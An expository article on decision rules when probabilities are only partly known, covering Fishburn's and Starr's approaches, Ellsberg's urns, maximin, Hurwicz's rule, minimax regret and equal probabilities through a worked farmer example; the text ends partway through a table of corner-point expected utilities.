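# Choosing when probabilities are only partly known: Fishburn's analysis, Starr's domain criterion and the rules that followed

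## Acts, states and incomplete probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when the outcome depends partly on things outside their control. Its standard advice is to weight each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest weighted average. But people often know the probabilities only partly. They may think one event likelier than another, or that some danger has at most an even chance of occurring. In 1965 Peter Fishburn, an American who worked in operations research (the mathematical study of how organisations should run things), examined how much of the standard advice still applies in such cases. Around the same time Martin Starr, an engineer who became a business professor, proposed taking the option that comes out best under the largest share of the probability assignments consistent with what is known.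 Economists, statisticians and philosophers have since added other rules.

### A decision as a table

The usual way to set out a decision is a table. Its rows are the options, which decision theorists call acts. Its columns are the states, the mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, remarks that the traditional phrase "states of nature" is a poor one, since a state can include what other people decide. The choice itself must not influence which state comes about. In this invented example there are four acts and three states:

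| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A, B and C could be crops, the states a dry, an average and a wet season, and S renting out the field for a fixed sum. The entries are utilities, which measure how much the farmer values each outcome on a scale where an even chance of 12 or 0 is worth as much as 6 for certain. They need not be proportional to money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738, as Hansson recounts, that an extra sum is worth less to a person the more they already have.

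Some acts can be compared without probabilities. One act statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Adding a fifth act with utilities (7, 7, 3) would be pointless because B would dominate it, being better in state 1 and equal in states 2 and 3. None of the four acts in the table dominates another. B comes close to dominating S, with utilities of 8 and 7 against 4 and 4 in the first two states, but its utility in state 3 is one lower.

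So the farmer needs probabilities. An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in the different states, each multiplied by the state's probability. With probabilities p1, p2 and p3 and utilities u1, u2 and u3, that is p1 × u1 + p2 × u2 + p3 × u3. If the three seasons are equally likely, A has an expected utility of 1/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0, or 4.67. The same calculation gives 6 for B, 6.33 for C and 4 for S, so the standard advice is to plant C.

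However, a small change in the probabilities can change which act is best. At probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the figures are 6.6 for A, 6.7 for B, 5.3 for C and 4 for S, so B is best. At 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A is best, with 7.6 against 6.8 for B. Few farmers could say with confidence which of these two sets of probabilities is right.

### Between exact odds and none

Textbooks long sorted decisions by what the chooser knows. Hansson quotes the best-known version, from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Under certainty, each act has one known outcome; under risk, the outcomes have known probabilities; under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown or are not even meaningful". Expected utility applies to decisions under risk. Four classical rules cover the case with no probabilities, using only the utilities.

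Hansson objects that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between full knowledge of the probabilities and none. One morning Hansson left home without an umbrella, not knowing the probability of rain but knowing that it was above 5 per cent and below 99. Hansson therefore reserves "ignorance" for a complete lack of probabilities and uses "uncertainty" more broadly, to include partial knowledge.

Whether partial knowledge of the probabilities is enough to settle a choice depends on the utilities as much as on the knowledge. In Hansson's umbrella example, taking the umbrella has utility 15 in any weather, while leaving it has utility 18 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of rain is one in six. Knowing only that the probability lies between 5 and 99 per cent does not settle the choice, because that range includes values on both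 sides of one in six. A forecast of "at most 10 per cent" would favour leaving the umbrella, even though the exact probability would still be unknown.

### The probability triangle

With three states there is a picture for all this. Draw a triangle and label its corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each standing for certainty about one state. Every other point has three coordinates, none of them negative, that add up to 1. *Generalization of Marion's Theorem* (2026), a paper in pure geometry, sets up its triangle in the same way; here the coordinates are the probabilities of the three states. Stand the triangle on the side that joins corners 1 and 2, with corner 3 at the top. The probability of state 3 is then the point's height as a fraction of the height of the triangle. Points on the bottom side give state 3 no chance, and the centre is the distribution with a third on each state.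 (Four states need a tetrahedron, and the general name is the probability simplex.)

A statement of partial knowledge cuts the triangle with one or more straight lines and throws away what lies on the wrong side. "State 1 is at least as likely as state 2" means p1 ≥ p2. The line where the two are equal runs from the top corner down to the middle of the bottom side, and the half containing corner 1 survives. Other statements cut in other places:

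| Statement | Where the cut runs | Share of the triangle that survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 is at least as likely as state 2 | From corner 3 to the midpoint of the opposite side | 1/2 |
| State 1 is at least twice as likely as state 2 | From corner 3 to the point (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| State 3 has a probability of at most 0.5 | Parallel to the bottom side, halfway up | 3/4 |
| State 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and state 2 as state 3 | Two lines that cross at the centre | 1/6 |
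| No state is more than twice as likely as another | Six lines, two through each corner, around a central hexagon | 1/10 |

The credal set is the set of all probability distributions that agree with what the decision maker knows. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The set is empty if the statements about the probabilities contradict one another. For example, the three states cannot have probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, because those add up to 1.1. If the decision maker knows all three probabilities exactly, the set contains a single distribution.

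If state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and state 3 has a probability of at most 0.5, the possible probabilities form a four-sided region of the triangle. Its corners, or extreme points, are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). Expected utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line in the triangle, so an act always reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the region. Act B has expected utilities of 8, 7.5, 5.25 and 5.5 at the four corners, so its expected utility ranges from 5.25 to 8 over the whole region. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same fact to find the highest and lowest probability of an event.

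*Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) gives conditions under which a set of distributions can represent a person's incomplete judgements of likelihood. The person judges one event at least as likely as another exactly when every distribution in the set gives it at least as high a probability. If some distributions make the first event more probable and others the second, the person does not rank the two.

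The set can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, the person has exact probabilities and the inequalities are a rough measurement of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds something like this view in the statistician I. J. Good, who compared the mind to a black box that emits judgements such as "X is more likely than Y", though Good may have meant the exact numbers inside only as a device for calculation. In the second, there is no exact number to measure. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size at all, and Levi held that on thin evidence an exact figure can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Recent applied work tends to describe the set as Levi did. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), on how much further research is worth to a decision maker, treats every distribution in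 the set as fit for an ordinary calculation and adds that the evidence does not justify selecting any one as uniquely correct.

### Fishburn and Starr

Fishburn (1936–2021) trained as an industrial engineer and took a doctorate in 1962 at the Case Institute of Technology under Russell Ackoff, a founder of operations research. According to the *Brief Biography* of Fishburn from INFORMS, the field's professional society, Fishburn wrote the dissertation alone, before finishing the required courses, and it became the book *Decision and Value Theory* (1964). Fishburn spent 1962 to 1970 at the Research Analysis Corporation in Virginia, later worked for 23 years at Bell Labs, and won the John von Neumann Theory Prize in 1996.

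*Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* (1965), from Fishburn's years in Virginia, keeps the maximisation of expected utility as the criterion of choice. Precise figures for the decision maker's own probabilities are often hard to get. Fishburn therefore uses "imprecise" measures, such as sets of inequalities and bounds, to look for an ordering of the acts by expected utility, or a partial ordering where a full one cannot be found.

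Starr (1927–2025) came to the subject from manufacturing. INFORMS's *In Memoriam* (2025) traces Starr's interest in product design to a job at the lock manufacturer Yale & Towne, after a degree from MIT. Starr earned a doctorate from Columbia in 1953, worked as a consultant, and then spent 32 years at Columbia's business school. Starr also edited the journal *Management Science* from 1967 to 1982.

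Later writers credit Starr with what they call the domain criterion and cite two works for it, the book *Product design and decision theory* (1963) and the article *A discussion of some normative criteria for decision-making under uncertainty* (1966). Some of them date the book to 1962, but the library catalogue and the publication list in INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of Starr both have 1963.

Fishburn and Starr ask different questions about the four-sided region above. Fishburn asks what expected utility can still settle there. It settles that B is better than S, because B is never worth less than 5.25 and S is always worth 4. It does not settle which of A, B and C is best, because A is best at the corner (1, 0, 0), B at (1/2, 1/2, 0) and C at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). On this analysis, the farmer could be told only not to choose S if B is available. Starr asks which act to take, and his rule compares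 the acts by how much of the region each is best in.

Fishburn could accept a partial answer because *Utility Theory* (1968) treats prescriptive theory as a way to help people find out what they prefer. They start with the judgements they feel fairly sure of, and the theory derives others from those. A gap in the ordering is then a reason to ask them for more judgements. This is little help to a farmer who must sow this week, who still faces Starr's kind of question about how to choose when the probabilities are only partly known.

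### Ellsberg's urns

Fishburn's approach assumes that a decision maker has probabilities, however hard they are to measure. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The paper challenged the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory that a person whose choices obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with definite probabilities.

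Ellsberg imagines two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. The ratio is unknown in Urn I, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. A correct bet wins $100. Ellsberg reports that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but would rather draw from Urn II whichever colour they bet on. No probabilities fit these preferences, because red would have to be likelier from Urn II than from Urn I, and so would black, but the probabilities of red and black in each urn must add up to 1.

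Another of Ellsberg's examples uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. One choice is between $100 on red and $100 on black. The other is between $100 on "red or yellow" and $100 on "black or yellow". People very commonly pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. In the triangle, the distributions that fit these facts about the urn form a line segment from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to (1/3, 0, 2/3), with the colours in the order red, black, yellow. Preferring red to black makes sense only on the half of the segment where the probability of black is below 1/3, and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense only on the half where it is above 1/3. The halves do not overlap, so no single distribution accounts for both choices.

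Ellsberg gathered the answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Ellsberg was impressed that many careful people stood by their choices after thinking the axioms over, and that Savage was one of them when last tested. Others, such as the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms or said they would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the pattern robust across many experiments but not universal, and cites later studies in which it was rarer than people usually suppose. It also reports a rival reading by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009): people offered bets by a stranger may suspect that the stranger can rig the odds, and this suspicion can lead someone with exact probabilities to make the same choices. The urn choices are therefore good evidence that not everyone acts on a single probability distribution,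 but weaker evidence about why they don't.

Fishburn's approach has difficulty here because, if a person has exact probabilities that are merely hard to measure, some distribution in the credal set must make sense of everything that person reasonably chooses. The encyclopedia credits this point to Katie Steele, who concluded in 2007 that a set of distributions can justify the choices of Ellsberg's subjects only if their beliefs are really indeterminate. If so, more careful questioning would not narrow the set to a single distribution, and the rule for choosing would also have to change. The classical rules that ignore probabilities do not explain the choices either. Ellsberg points out that all four bets on the single urn have the same best and worst payoffs, so a rule based only on those payoffs would leave people indifferent.

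## Rules that use no probabilities

The four classical rules need only the utilities in the farmer's table, not the chance of a dry season. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, traces the oldest, equal probabilities, to Jakob Bernoulli in 1713 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in 1945. Minimax regret came from Jürg Niehans in 1948 and from Savage in 1951, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz added a fourth rule in 1951. On the farmer's table they disagree:

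| Rule | A | B | C | S | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin (lowest utility) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | S |
| Hurwicz (halfway between lowest and highest utility) | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4 | C |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, where less is better) | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8 | B |
| Equal probabilities (average utility) | 4.67 | 6 | 6.33 | 4 | C |

A version of Hurwicz's rule that gives more weight to the highest utility selects A, so each of the four acts is selected by at least one rule.

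### Maximin

Under maximin, the farmer finds the lowest utility of each act, min(u1, u2, u3), and chooses the act whose lowest utility is highest. The lowest utility is 0 for A and 3 for both B and C, while S is worth 4 in any season, so the farmer rents out the field.

Maximin, which plans for the worst, makes sense in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the opponent is trying to bring the worst about. Luce and Raiffa (1957) point out in *Games and Decisions* that nature has no such aim. They compare an act worth 0 in one state and 100 in another with an act worth 1 in both. Maximin favours the second act, and would still favour it if the 100 rose to a million and the 1 fell to 0.00001. They allow that such a cautious rule may suit some situations.

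Under maximin, adding the same payment to every act in one state can also change which act is chosen. Suppose the government promises every landowner a wet-season payment worth 5 units of utility, whatever they do with the field. The utilities of A, B, C and S in state 3 become 5, 8, 15 and 9, and their lowest utilities are now 2, 7, 3 and 4. The farmer who follows maximin therefore switches from S to B.

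The strongest objection to choosing S involves a mixed act, which picks among the acts by a chance device with fixed odds. Suppose the farmer draws a number from 1 to 1,000 and plants A on 1 to 100, B on 101 to 525 and C on anything higher. In a dry season the expected utility is 0.1 × 12 + 0.425 × 8 + 0.475 × 3, or 6.025, and it is the same in an average or wet season. No other mixture guarantees more, because if the probabilities of a dry, average and wet season are 0.475, 0.1625 and 0.3625, then A, B and C each have an expected utility of 6.025, and S has 4. A coin toss between B and C also beats S in every season, with expected utilities of 5.5 in a dry season and 6.5 in an average or wet one.

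A defender of S can reply that these figures are averages over the draw. If the draw selects B and the season is wet, the farmer gets 3, less than the rent. But the farmer's utility scale already allows for such risks, so someone who accepts the scale and the use of a draw has little reason to choose S.

### Weighting the best and the worst

Hurwicz wanted a rule for cases in which the evidence is too thin for any probabilities. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post on the rule's history, it first appeared in its usual form in a three-page discussion paper of February 1951. A person chooses a weight h between 0 and 1 and scores each act at

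h × highest utility + (1 − h) × lowest utility.

When h is 0 this is maximin, and when h is 1 only the best case counts. Luce and Raiffa describe a way to find a person's weight h, which is the sure utility the person says is as good as an act worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

The farmer's scores are 12h for A, 3 + 5h for B, 3 + 7h for C and 4 for S. S is best when h is below 1/7, C when h is between 1/7 and 0.6, and A when h is above 0.6. B is never best, because C has the same lowest utility and a greater highest utility. B's utility of 7 in an average season does not affect its score, which uses only its highest and lowest utilities.

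Luce and Raiffa press this objection with an example that has a hundred states. One act is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other ninety-nine, and a second act is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in the rest. Hurwicz's rule scores the two acts the same whatever the weight, but critics find it obvious that the first is better. The reply on Hurwicz's behalf is that the critics assume the true state is more likely to be one of the ninety-nine than state 1. A completely ignorant person has no reason to think so, and should see the problem as having two states, "state 1" and "some other state".

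Hurwicz's rule also gives odd results for mixtures. At h = 0.6, A and C tie at 7.2. A coin toss between them has expected utilities of 7.5, 4 and 5, and scores 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 4, or 6.1. Under this rule, the farmer is indifferent between the crops but prefers either one to letting a coin decide. Only a weight of 0, which is maximin, always avoids this. Luce and Raiffa imagine Hurwicz saying, half in jest, that having to use 0 would be no great hardship, since Hurwicz started from maximin and added the weight to satisfy people who found it too pessimistic.

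### Minimax regret

An act's regret in a state is the difference between the highest utility that any available act has in that state and the utility of the act itself. Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. In a dry season A is best with 12, so planting B, with 8, means a regret of 4. The full set is:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
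| A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| S | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Savage offered minimax regret as an improvement on maximin, and it avoids two of maximin's troubles. In Luce and Raiffa's first example, the act worth 0 or 100 has a largest regret of 1 and the sure 1 has a largest regret of 99, so the rule selects the gamble. The wet-season payment makes no difference because it raises every utility in state 3 by the same 5 units, which leaves the regrets unchanged.

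The problem is that the farmer's choice depends on acts the farmer does not choose. Suppose the seed merchant runs out of A. The best utility in a dry season is now 8, which reduces the largest regret of C to 5 and that of S to 6, while B's stays at 7. The farmer, who was about to plant B, now plants C. C has a smaller largest regret than A, B or S when compared with each one separately, yet the farmer chooses B when all four are available.

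The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, considered this a very serious objection. Luce and Raiffa illustrate it with a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis, thinking the answer must be yes or no. When a nurse points out that "undecided" is also allowed, the doctor changes the answer to no. Luce and Raiffa admit that a new option can sometimes be a good reason to change one's mind. A diner who has ordered salmon in an unfamiliar restaurant may switch to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves snails, because only good restaurants do. The farmer has no such reason, because a shortage of seed is not evidence about the weather.

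Defenders of the rule have replaced the broken principle with a weaker one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which builds on earlier axioms for minimax regret, requires stability only when no added act is strictly better than all the old ones in any state. The farmer's table fits this principle. S is not the best act in any season, so removing it changes no regrets and B remains the choice. Removing A does change the regrets, because A is the best act in a dry season. The two sides disagree about whether that is a reason to plant something else.

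### Equal probabilities

A person who follows the principle of insufficient reason treats all states as equally likely when they have no reason to think one more likely than another. With n states, an act's score is (u1 + u2 + ... + un)/n. In the farmer's table, C has the highest score, 6.33.

The result depends on how the farmer lists the states. Suppose the farmer divides the dry season into dry with a windy spring and dry with a calm spring, a difference that affects none of the utilities. There are now four states, each with probability one quarter, so A and B tie at 6.5 and C falls to 5.5. If the dry season is divided into three, A wins with 7.6 against 6.8 for B. (A similar difficulty affects Starr's rule.) One can answer that a sensible person would not find the states equally likely under every list. Luce and Raiffa think this answer is weak as long as nobody has said what "equally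 likely" means in practice.

Sinn offers a better defence, from two assumptions. One is that the person can rank the options consistently. The other is the independence axiom, by which swapping one prize in a lottery for another that is equally good leaves the lottery equally good. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take act A, worth 12, 2 and 0 in the three states. Move the utilities along by one state to get (0, 12, 2), and again to get (2, 0, 12).
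2. Someone who preferred one of these three acts to another would be showing that they thought some state more plausible. A completely ignorant person must therefore find all three equally good.
3. Let a fair three-way draw select one of them. By the independence axiom, the draw is as good as A itself.
4. Whatever the season, the draw gives 12, 2 or 0 with a chance of one in three each. So A is worth the same as a lottery whose odds are known to be a third each.

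This shows what complete ignorance implies once the list of states is given. As for which list to use, Sinn answers that the probabilities are the person's own and may depend on what they have thought of. Savage had raised the case of an urn holding two white balls, two black ones or one of each, from which someone draws both balls. The chance of drawing one of each colour is 1/3 if the states are the three possible contents, and 1/2 if they are the four possible sequences of colours. Sinn advises a person with no reason to prefer either list to give each a weight of one half, which makes the chance 5/12.

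If the farmer does the same with the three-state and four-state lists, the dry season gets 5/12 and the other two get 7/24 each. B then scores highest at 6.25, followed by C at 5.92 and A at 5.58. This is coherent as an account of personal probability, but the choice no longer follows from ignorance alone, because it depends on which lists the farmer happened to think of.

The independence axiom is also open to dispute, and people who follow maximin violate it. An act worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other has the same lowest utility as the act with those values swapped, but a coin toss between the two guarantees an expected 0.5, so maximin ranks the toss higher. Sinn defends the axiom with an argument that Raiffa made about Ellsberg's urns. If a coin decides which colour to bet on in the urn with the unknown ratio, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. Sinn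 reports that people typically say they would pay no more for this bet than for one on a colour they name themselves, but would pay more for a bet on the urn known to be half red and half black. Sinn concludes that they have made a mistake. They could also escape the contradiction by valuing the coin toss more highly, as the mixed act with 6.025 suggests they might, but this would mean giving up the independence axiom.

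### Why no rule has every good property

Counterexamples like these can be traded indefinitely, and in the early 1950s several theorists tried listing the properties a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made a study of this kind, and in 1954 published a paper under the same title. Chernoff published another that year, and Luce and Raiffa's own list mixes Chernoff's axioms with those of Milnor, Hurwicz and others. The properties below are the ones that matter most for comparing the four rules, and the entries follow from the rules' definitions:

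| Property | Maximin | Hurwicz (h above 0) | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling the states changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An act that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removing an unchosen act changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same bonus for every act in one state changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
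| Splitting a state in two changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing two equally good acts never gives a worse one | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No rule for ranking acts can have all of the first five properties. Suppose A, worth (12, 2, 0), is compared with an act worth (7, 7, 0). Subtracting 7 from both acts in state 1 and 2 from both in state 2 cannot affect their ranking, by the bonus property. This leaves (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), which differ only in the labels of the states, so the two acts are equally good. Moving utility from one state to another therefore makes an act neither better nor worse. Two such moves turn A into an act worth 4.67 in every state, which is its average. Any other act can be evened out in the same way, so a rule with the first four properties must rank acts by their averages. That is the equal-probabilities rule, and it lacks the fifth property.

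The derivation uses acts that the farmer does not have and assumes that the ranking of two acts stays the same whatever other acts are available. Minimax regret violates this assumption, so the derivation does not apply to it.

The splitting property leads instead to rules that depend only on the highest and lowest utilities. Let X be a bet that pays 1 unless the season is dry, and Y a bet that pays 1 only if it is dry. With two states, "dry" and "not dry", X and Y differ only in labels, so they are equally good. Splitting "not dry" into average and wet should change nothing, so X and Y, now written (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) with the states in the order dry, average, wet, are still equally good. But (1, 0, 0) is (0, 0, 1) with the states relabelled, so (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) are equally good, though the first is better in an average season and never worse. Any bet (0, x, 1) with x between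 0 and 1 lies between them and must be equally good too, so the middle utility makes no difference.

Hurwicz proved a general version of this in 1951 and later improved it with the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, takes their axioms as convincing grounds for rejecting equal probabilities and minimax regret, and as strong support for Hurwicz's rule. These conclusions could equally be reasons to doubt the axioms. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* observes, adding the requirement that a statewise dominant act rank higher leads to a contradiction, because (0, 1, 1) would then have to beat (0, 0, 1). The post is by an admirer of Hurwicz's approach who has come to think that looking only at the best and worst cases is too restrictive.

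The first property, that relabelling the states changes nothing, is the most open to question for a person with some knowledge. It is reasonable only if the person has no reason to think any state more likely than another, and a farmer who believes that dry seasons are more common than wet ones has such a reason. Luce and Raiffa state a theorem that requires neither the relabelling property nor the splitting property. It keeps the bonus and mixture properties, strengthens the property about unchosen acts, and requires that nobody choose a statewise dominated act. Any rule that meets these conditions selects only acts with the highest expected utility under some fixed probability distribution. The axioms do not determine the distribution, and Luce and Raiffa say it should depend on the person's information.

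### Manski's case for regret

Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has argued for minimax regret in medicine and public policy. Manski (2026) concedes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that if no act dominates the others, nobody can show that a choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable. Maximin and minimax regret are both attempts to do tolerably well whatever the truth turns out to be. Manski prefers to judge an act by how far it falls short of the best choice in each state, since this measures the loss from not knowing the true state.

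The difference matters when choosing between an old treatment and a new one. Suppose we know only that between 50 and 60 per cent of patients survive on the old treatment, and between 30 and 90 per cent on the new one. Maximin favours the old treatment, because 50 is more than 30. Minimax regret favours the new one, because keeping the old treatment could lose 40 points of survival (90 against 50), while switching could lose only 30 (60 against 30). If a health service can divide its patients, Manski's formula gives the new treatment to 40/(40 + 30), or 57 per cent of them, which reduces the largest possible loss to about 17 points. The farmer could also divide the field, if the utilities averaged in proportion to the land under each crop. Planting 9/19 of it with A and 10/19 with C would give the smallest maximum regret, 4.74. None of the land would go to B, which minimax regret chooses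 when the field can't be divided.

Manski's other argument is against how medical researchers use hypothesis tests. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he objects that the usual test allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment but a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one, with no stated reason for the difference. The test also takes no account of how much patients lose from each error. Regret treats both errors the same way, multiplying the chance of each by the size of the loss. This is a strong argument against the tests but a weaker one against other decision rules, since expected utility also takes the size of losses into account.

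In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) compare the rules when a person gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it as a possibility. The weights need not add up to 1. Weighted forms of minimax regret and expected utility meet all three of their conditions for a reasonable rule, but weighted maximin can fail two. If all utilities are positive, for example, adding a state with a weight of 0 brings every act's lowest weighted utility down to 0, so all the acts tie. This failure disappears if all utilities are negative, but giving a state more weight can still switch the choice away from the act that is best in that state. Both failures come from multiplying utilities by weights, so they are weaker evidence against ordinary maximin than they seem.

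Their paper suggests a reply to the objection that removing A should not move the farmer from B to C. They want a theory that helps people choose well in practice, unlike axiomatic work, which they say values consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. The reply works best when the set of options is fixed, as it often is for a health service. It is less convincing for the farmer, whose options really do change when the seed merchant runs short.

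Manski's rule can also use partial knowledge if each possible probability counts as a state. Dominitz and Manski describe a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat at once. Monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill. Treatment is worth the same in both cases, say 0.8, so it is better when the probability of illness is above 0.2. If the doctor knows only that this probability lies between 0.05 and 0.25, monitoring could fall short of treatment by at most 0.05 in expected utility, and treatment could fall short of monitoring by at most 0.15. Minimax regret therefore selects monitoring. Maximin over the same range selects treatment, because the expected utility of monitoring could be as low as 0.75.

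In problems of this form, the minimax-regret choice depends on whether the midpoint of the range is above or below the threshold. Laplace's rule, which treats every probability in the range as equally likely, leads to the same choice, so these cases give no reason to prefer minimax regret. In Hansson's umbrella example, the midpoint of the range from 5 to 99 per cent is 52 per cent, far above the threshold of one in six, so the minimax-regret choice is to take the umbrella.

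## Fishburn's method: comparing expected utilities under inequalities and bounds

Under the classical rules, the farmer should choose the same act whether dry seasons come every other year or once a century. Fishburn keeps expected utility as the criterion and uses what the farmer knows about the probabilities. In the 1965 paper these are "personalistic", meaning they express the decision maker's own degrees of belief. A farmer who cannot say whether the chance of a dry season is 0.3 or 0.35 may still be sure that it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and these bounds can be enough to rank some of the acts.

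### Comparing two acts

To compare B with A, subtract A's utility from B's in each state. The differences are −4, 5 and 3, so B's expected utility exceeds A's by

−4 × p1 + 5 × p2 + 3 × p3.

B's lead over A in expected utility depends on the distribution, so the farmer looks for the distribution in the credal set that makes the lead smallest. If the smallest lead is positive, B has the higher expected utility under every distribution that fits the farmer's knowledge, and B dominates A over the credal set. If it is zero, B's expected utility is never lower than A's. If it is negative, the farmer repeats the test with the two acts swapped. If neither act passes, the two stay unranked.

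When the farmer knows nothing, the credal set is the whole triangle and the smallest lead is the lowest of the three differences, so the test reduces to statewise dominance. The set is a single point if the farmer knows the probabilities exactly, and the test is then the ordinary comparison of expected utilities. Each new piece of knowledge shrinks the set, which can add results to the ranking but never overturn one, because an act that is ahead everywhere in a region is ahead everywhere in any part of it.

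Finding the smallest lead is a linear programme, which means making a weighted sum of unknowns as small or as large as possible, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns. Here the unknowns are the probabilities and the weights are the differences in utility. The probabilities cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must fit whatever else the farmer has said about them. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) also describes the minimum of an expected utility over a set of distributions as a linear programme whenever there are finitely many states and statements.

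Checking the corners of the credal set is enough to find the answer, because the differences (−4, 5, 3) can be treated as the utilities of an imaginary act, and an act's expected utility always reaches its minimum at a corner.

### Handing out the probability

Suppose the farmer puts the probability of a dry season between 0.2 and 0.45, an average season between 0.2 and 0.5, and a wet season between 0.1 and 0.4. The lower bounds add up to 0.5 and the upper bounds to 1.35, so the bounds do not contradict each other.

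With bounds on single states, the farmer can solve the linear programme by hand. To find A's highest expected utility:

1. Give every state its lower bound, which is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This leaves 0.5 to hand out.
2. Begin with the state where A pays most, the dry season, worth 12. Its upper bound leaves room for another 0.25, which brings it to 0.45.
3. Move to the state where A pays next most, the average season, worth 2. It has room for 0.3 but only 0.25 is left, so it also ends at 0.45.
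4. The wet season stays at 0.1. A's expected utility is 0.45 × 12 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 6.3.

Handing out the 0.5 in the opposite order gives the lowest value. The wet season goes up to 0.4 and the average season gets the remaining 0.2, for a distribution of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and an expected utility of 3.2. The steps for the highest value work because, in any other distribution, some state has more than its lower bound while a state with higher utility has less than its upper bound. Moving a little probability from the first state to the second raises the expected utility.

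Combining the bounds directly gives the wrong range. Using the lower bounds for the dry and average seasons makes A worth 12 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2, or 2.8, but that would need a wet season with probability 0.6, which the farmer has ruled out. Freeling (1981), a decision analyst, points out in *Alternate Theories of Belief and the Implications for Incoherence*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, that the imprecision in one probability can be tied to the imprecision in another. For example, adding the separate bounds for dry and average seasons gives a range from 0.4 to 0.95 for the chance that the season is one or the other, but the bounds on a wet season show that this chance must lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Freeling therefore advises analysts to ask about the probabilities of such combined events directly as well as calculating them, and to use any disagreement to improve both answers.

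The same steps give B a range from 5.6 to 7.05, which overlaps A's range of 3.2 to 6.3, so the ranges alone do not settle the choice. Applying the same steps to the differences (−4, 5, 3) gives B's smallest lead over A. The probability of the dry season, where B does worst against A, goes up to 0.45. The wet season comes next and takes the remaining 0.25, which brings it to 0.35, and the average season stays at 0.2. B's lead is then −1.8 + 1 + 1.05 = 0.25. B therefore beats A by at least 0.25 for any probabilities within the bounds, and the farmer can rule out A.

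The ranges mislead because they set A's best case against B's worst case, and these occur under different distributions. When A reaches 6.3, the chance of a dry season is as high as the bounds allow, and B is worth 7.05. The expected utilities at all the corners show this. The region has six, one for each order in which the farmer could hand out the spare probability:

| Dry, average, wet | A | B | C | B's lead over A | B's lead over C |
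| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 6.3 | 7.05 | 5.05 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | 5.8 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 2.4 | −1.4 |

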